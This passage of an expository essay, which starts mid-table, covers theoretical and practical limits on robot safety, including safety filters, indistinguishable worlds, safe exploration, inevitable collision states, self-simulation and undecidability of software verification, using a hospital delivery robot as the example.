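| Source of the latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block collisions accepted | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
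| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The first filter met its 2% target, yet it accepted 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. The target is an average over all dangers, so a filter can meet it by handling the walls well even if it handles the block badly. A hospital that saw only the 2% figure would not know that the robot was much worse at recognizing danger from the block.

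The separate encoder did much better. With its filter, the ball reached as many goals as with no filter, while the share of runs that ended in contact with the block fell from 11% to 1%, and the share that ended in contact with a wall fell from 37% to 6%. Mootz and colleagues tested only one maze and one world model, and they calibrated using random actions rather than the ones a planner would choose.

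A second encoder can recover information that the first one discards, but only if the camera recorded it. It retained information about the block because its training data included labelled collisions with blocks, and nobody can label a hazard that nobody has thought of. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user show the robot a picture of a new situation to avoid, without retraining the filter. This helps only when someone present recognises the danger.

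### Surviving the first surprise

Even when the encoder keeps all the relevant information, the robot can detect a prediction error only after it has acted, so it can learn from its first error only if it survives the consequences of that action.

Suppose the hospital robot is travelling at 1.2 metres per second and rolls onto a patch like Cao and Bansal's, which raises its speed to 1.8. A trolley stands 1 metre ahead. The robot compares predictions with observations 15 times a second, so it detects the error within 12 centimetres. It then brakes fully, at 0.8 metres per second squared, but needs another 2 metres to stop. It hits the trolley at about 1.35 metres per second, faster than it was going before it reached the patch. Even instant detection would have reduced the impact speed only to about 1.28 metres per second.

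If the robot had entered the patch at 0.8 metres per second, it would have stopped in time. But engineers can calculate that speed only by assuming that no patch multiplies the robot's speed by more than 1.5. A small proven safety layer needs the same kind of assumption. The robot can't learn this limit from its own errors, because the limit has to hold before the first error.

Detection is still useful once there is such a limit. A robot that has crossed a floor slowly and found its predictions accurate has some reason to go faster there, as long as the floor stays the same. It has to slow down again at the door of a new wing, which it will do only if it can tell that the wing is new or someone has marked the door on its map.

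## Limits that a more accurate model does not remove

Even if the hospital robot has slowed down in the new wing and every prediction it has made there has come true, it may still hurt someone. Its observations may fit two situations that call for opposite actions, or it may not have time to avoid a collision. Logic also limits how fully a machine can simulate itself and what any program can work out about other programs.

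### Two worlds that look the same

The robot is too close to a pillar to stop and has to pass it on the left or the right. A patient is sitting on each side. The floor on one side is polished, and the robot would skid into the patient there, but its sensors cannot tell polished floor from unpolished.

1. In world 1 the left side is polished, and in world 2 the right side is. Everything the robot has observed so far is the same in both.
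2. The robot chooses on the basis of what it has observed, so it goes left with the same probability, q, in both worlds.
3. In world 1 it hits a patient with probability q, and in world 2 with probability 1 − q.
4. The two probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

Therefore, no policy is safe in both worlds, and none can guarantee more than a 50% chance of staying safe. A perfect self-model would not help, because the worlds differ only in the floor. A world model that fits the robot's observations better would not help either, because both worlds already fit them perfectly.

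*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar case the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. The paper sorts earlier research by how it avoids this problem. Some studies assume that the agent can recover from any error, some give the agent enough knowledge in advance, and some let it ask for help.

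The proof holds only if both worlds are possible, the robot must act before it can learn more, and every available action is dangerous in one of the worlds. It does not apply if engineers know that no floor in the building is slippery enough to cause a skid, because then neither world is possible. It also does not apply if the robot can safely stop and wait in both worlds.

### Keeping a way back

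A robot that learns by exploring faces this problem repeatedly. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, meaning that the robot can get from any state to any other and so can reverse any mistake. This assumption fails for most physical machines. A robot helicopter that crashes, for example, cannot fly back to where it started.

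One proposal is to allow only δ-safe policies, meaning that a robot recalled at a random moment can return to its starting point with probability at least δ. The robot must have a single return policy that works with that probability across all the worlds its model allows.

In a hospital version of one of their examples, the robot could go through a door that locks behind it into a room with two exits. One exit leads back to the corridor and the other to a stairwell, and the robot considers both arrangements equally likely. It knows that a way back exists, but any route it chooses has only a 50% chance of leading back. If δ, the required probability of being able to return, is 99%, the robot must not go through the door.

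Moldovan and Abbeel also warn against averaging the possible worlds into a single model. Suppose a door either always opens when the robot pushes it or never does, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each push works half the time, so ten pushes would have a 99.9% chance of opening the door. The robot's real chance of getting out is 50%, however often it pushes.

### What waiting costs

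Prior knowledge can let a robot extend its safe area step by step. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) starts from a model that gives a set of possible next states for each action. The robot stays within a zone by taking only actions whose possible next states are all in that zone. Its observations there shrink the sets of possible next states, which may allow the zone to grow.

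The safe zone can provably grow only if observations inside it reduce the uncertainty outside it, which requires some assumption of continuity. Suppose the robot measures a braking deceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared, and engineers know that this changes by at most 0.1 per metre of floor. One metre further on, it must be at least 0.7. The robot can move forward at a speed suited to 0.7, measure again, and repeat. A sharp edge between matt and polished floor would break the assumption, and the robot would have no warning.

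Even when the assumption is true, the robot may leave some safe places unexplored because it cannot confirm from inside its zone that they are safe. Yang and colleagues call safe exploration without any prior model "almost impossible".

Waiting requires less knowledge, but it can last forever. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent that can act or abstain. When it abstains, it always earns 0 and learns nothing about what acting would have earned. Acting in a familiar situation earns a positive reward, and the reward for acting changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance from that situation.

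Suppose acting earns 1 in a familiar situation, and the reward can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance from it. The agent then faces 100 decisions, all 100 units away. In one possible world, acting still earns 1 there, and in another it earns −99. An agent that acts even once loses at least 99 if it is in the second world, and an agent that never acts gives up 100 if it is in the first. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can avoid losses on this scale in both worlds. They recommend abstaining every time when acting could be catastrophic, so a hospital robot that followed this advice would never make deliveries in a sufficiently unfamiliar wing.

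A robot can get past this deadlock by asking a human mentor for help. But *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an agent must either keep asking or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. According to the paper, the agent can become self-sufficient when the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn and advice about one situation carries over to similar ones. A porter who always says "slow down where the floor shines" would probably meet both conditions, if the robot can see the shine.

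### Collisions that are already inevitable

A robot with complete knowledge of its surroundings can still find out too late that it is going to crash. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, gives three criteria for a robot deciding how to move:

- It should consider its own dynamics.
- It should consider how the objects around it will move.
- It should reason over an unlimited time, or at least until it reaches a goal where it will be safe.

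Suppose a porter who cannot see over a bed is pushing it towards the hospital robot at 1 metre per second. The robot is travelling towards the bed at 1.2 metres per second and can brake, or accelerate backwards, at 0.8 metres per second squared. If the bed were still, the robot would need 0.9 metres to stop. Because the bed is moving, the robot needs a gap of 2.4 metres to stop by the time the bed reaches it. To avoid being hit at all, it has to brake and then reverse until it is moving as fast as the bed. This takes a gap of about 3 metres by Fraichard's formula, (v + V)²/2a, where v is the robot's speed, V is the bed's speed and a is the robot's braking rate.

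The robot then has to keep reversing. If the corridor behind it is a dead end and the porter never stops, the bed will hit the robot however far away it started. With 20 metres of corridor behind it, the robot has about 20 seconds, so a simulation covering only the next 10 seconds would show no collision.

Fraichard calls this an inevitable collision state. A state s is one if

∀φ ∃t: φ(s, t) is a collision

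where φ is any course of action the robot could follow from s, and φ(s, t) is its state at time t. Every course leads to a collision, although different courses may lead to different ones. In such a state, a perfect model can only predict the crash. The robot has to use its model earlier, so that it never enters the state.

Fraichard applied the criteria to museum guide robots and an automated wheelchair that had worked in crowds without noticeable collision problems. Each violated at least one criterion. The guides Rhino, Minerva and Robox, for instance, took their own dynamics into account but treated moving people as stationary. Fraichard conjectures that the robots avoided collisions only because people got out of the way, and that they might have hit someone in a crowd of blind people.

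The criteria are less demanding if nothing else moves, because the robot then only has to look as far ahead as its own stopping time. They are also less demanding if the robot moves slowly enough to ignore its dynamics.

### When nobody knows where people will go

Fraichard assumed that the robot knows how everything around it will move. *Relaxing the Inevitable Collision State Concept* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2011) drops this assumption and requires only an upper limit on everyone's speed. It represents a person's possible positions as a disc whose radius grows at that maximum speed, and it treats every point the robot cannot see as a possible moving object.

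After 25 seconds, a porter who walks at 1.6 metres per second could be anywhere within 40 metres of where she started. On a ward 40 metres long, that is the whole ward, so no path is certain to stay clear of her for more than 25 seconds. A more accurate model of how she walks would not solve this, because the uncertainty is about where she will decide to go.

Bouraine and colleagues therefore settle for passive safety, a weaker guarantee that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. The robot must now avoid states from which it cannot stop before a collision, whatever it does. To identify them, it only has to look ahead by its braking time, which is 1.5 seconds for the hospital robot at 1.2 metres per second. The porter can cover only 2.4 metres in that time.

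If everything that moves obeyed the same rule, nothing would collide. A hospital could program a fleet of robots to follow it, but could not ensure that patients would.

Stronger guarantees are possible in special cases. Bouraine and colleagues cite a proof that a robot on a flat floor can always avoid moving objects if its top speed is a large enough multiple of theirs. But a hospital robot that much faster than the people around it would itself be a hazard. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* achieves unlimited motion safety in two special cases, but concludes that this is impossible in general.

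Deciding also takes time, and Fraichard points out elsewhere that a robot among moving objects has only a limited time to choose a motion. The same limit restricted how far ahead the robot in the corridor experiment could look.

### Simulating the simulator

A robot that simulates itself completely has to simulate everything that affects its behaviour, including its own simulator. The simulated simulator contains another one, and so on without end.

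Simulating the consequence engine itself almost immediately takes too long to be practical. In the corridor experiment, the engine could run about 30 simulations, each covering 10 seconds, in every half-second cycle. If the simulated robot also ran a consequence engine twice per simulated second, each simulation would contain 20 cycles of 30 further simulations, for a total of 18,000. At the same speed, these would take five minutes instead of half a second, and adding one more level would increase the time to 50 hours.

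Memory also limits a robot's model of itself. A computer with n bits of memory can be in 2ⁿ states, and it needs all n bits to record which one it is in. An exact simulation of its own state would leave no memory for modeling the corridor. A program can contain a full copy of its own code, so the difficulty is in running that copy in complete detail.

A separate limit applies however much computing power the robot has. Suppose a forecaster inside the robot outputs a forecast of whether the robot will go left or right at a fork, and the controller reads the forecast and does the opposite. Any forecast will then be wrong, and if the forecaster outputs nothing, it has not made a forecast. So no forecaster can always be right about this robot. Logicians call this a diagonal argument.

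The argument works only if the robot receives the forecast before it acts and can act against it, so an engineer who kept her forecast secret could still be right every time.

Winfield's consequence engine predicts what would happen if the robot took each action, not which action it will take. When the engine predicts that the robot will hit a trolley if it drives on, the robot can therefore do something else without contradicting the prediction. The simulated robot runs a copy of the ordinary controller without the engine, which avoids an endless regress of simulations within simulations. As a result, the simulated robot may drive into something that the real one would have avoided by using the engine to switch to another action.

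The best reply to both arguments is that a robot can be safe without completely predicting its own behavior. A small proven safety layer does not have to predict what the controller will choose, so it works equally well whether the controller does what was predicted or the opposite.

### Programs that no program can check

No tool can correctly determine whether a robot's software is safe for every program it might be given. By Rice's theorem, which *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) discusses as a topic for teaching, no algorithm can decide a non-trivial semantic property for every possible program. A semantic property concerns what a program does rather than how its code is written, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. "Never orders the motors to exceed 1.2 metres per second" is such a property.

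Rice's theorem generalises Turing's proof that no checker can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then loops forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "never stops", so the checker would be wrong either way.

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, use the halting problem to challenge the idea that a robot could always act ethically. In their thought experiment, a villain who claims to have reformed gives a robot the source code of software she wrote for a railway switch. The robot should release her if the software will never send a train towards workers on the track, and detain her otherwise. The right answer exists and the robot has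 all the information, but no algorithm can find the answer in every case.

The proof builds the halting problem into the switch's software. The villain could write software that, after receiving n signals, runs n steps of some other program. If that program has stopped by then, the switch sends a train towards the workers. The software is therefore dangerous if and only if the other program eventually stops. The software always responds quickly, so a promise that it contains no infinite loops would not help the robot.

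Englert and colleagues acknowledge that such cases may be rare and artificial. They also recommend making formal verification mandatory for intelligent machines, which would require a manufacturer to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. Undecidability does not prevent this, because the manufacturer can choose software it knows how to prove safe. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* correctly says that verification tools cannot offer total guarantees over all programs, but a proof about one program can still be complete for that program.

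### Finite programs and cautious checks

The theorems apply to programs with unlimited memory, but a robot's computer has a fixed amount. With fixed inputs, its program must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so a checker could in principle explore every possibility. However, 300 bits of memory, less than 40 bytes, allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Model checking is practical only if engineers keep the program small or find a way to treat many states as one.

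Another option is a cautious check that rejects every unsafe design but may also reject some safe ones. Moldovan and Abbeel use one for exploration. They prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and they replace the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check efficiently. Every policy that meets the stricter condition is δ-safe, but the robot may explore less than it safely could. Their method handled grids of up to 50 by 100 squares.

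The railway could similarly avoid the villain's puzzle by fitting a mechanical lock that stops the switch from being set to the workers' track. The workers would then be safe whatever her software does, although the robot could still not determine whether to release her.

Rakow (2022), in *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems*, gives a more general positive result for machines that act on their beliefs. ("Doxastic" means "relating to belief".) Engineers specify four things:

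- a finite model of the domain, including what the environment can do
- a finite set of beliefs the machine could hold
- the observations and background knowledge available to it
- a ranked list of goals, such as avoiding collisions first and making a left turn second

Rakow sketches a proof that an algorithm can then decide whether some way of forming beliefs would let the machine achieve its goals down to a given rank. The machine must succeed whatever the environment does, and must always choose an action that is best according to its current beliefs. If such a way of forming beliefs exists, the algorithm can also construct it.

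The requirement about beliefs excludes machines that succeed for the wrong reasons. In one example, a car should turn across the path of an oncoming car only if the other car is fast enough to clear the junction first. The turning car believes that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow, but its sensor always swaps the two colours. It would choose correctly every time if it turned when it believed that turning would cause a crash and waited otherwise. Rakow doesn't count this as deciding autonomously, because the car would be acting against its own predictions.

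This result solves the problem of undecidability but not that of indistinguishable worlds. If engineers put both versions of the polished floor into the domain and gave the robot no safe alternative, the algorithm would correctly report that no solution exists. If they left out polished floors, it might return a robot that skids. Rakow treats the model as true during design and leaves the differences between the model and the real world to later stages.

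### Which limits matter most in practice

For a robot on a hospital ward, the most serious limit is that it may be unable to tell which of several possible environments it is in. The usual solution is to wait, but a moving robot has to stop first. If it cannot tell what kind of floor it is on, it does not know how far it will travel before stopping, so someone still has to specify in advance the minimum braking it can rely on.

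The next limit is that the robot can't know how people will move. This affects every trip, but engineers can deal with it by settling for passive safety and leaving the robot enough room to stop.

Undecidability matters less, because it rules out only a checker that can correctly judge every possible program. A hospital can refuse any robot whose manufacturer has not supplied a proof, or run unproven software under a layer that can override it. In practice, the difficulties are that proofs take a lot of computing time and cautious checks reject some good designs.

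The limits on self-simulation matter least. They prevent a robot from always predicting exactly what it will do, but a guarantee that it will stop in time requires only bounds on its reaction time and braking.
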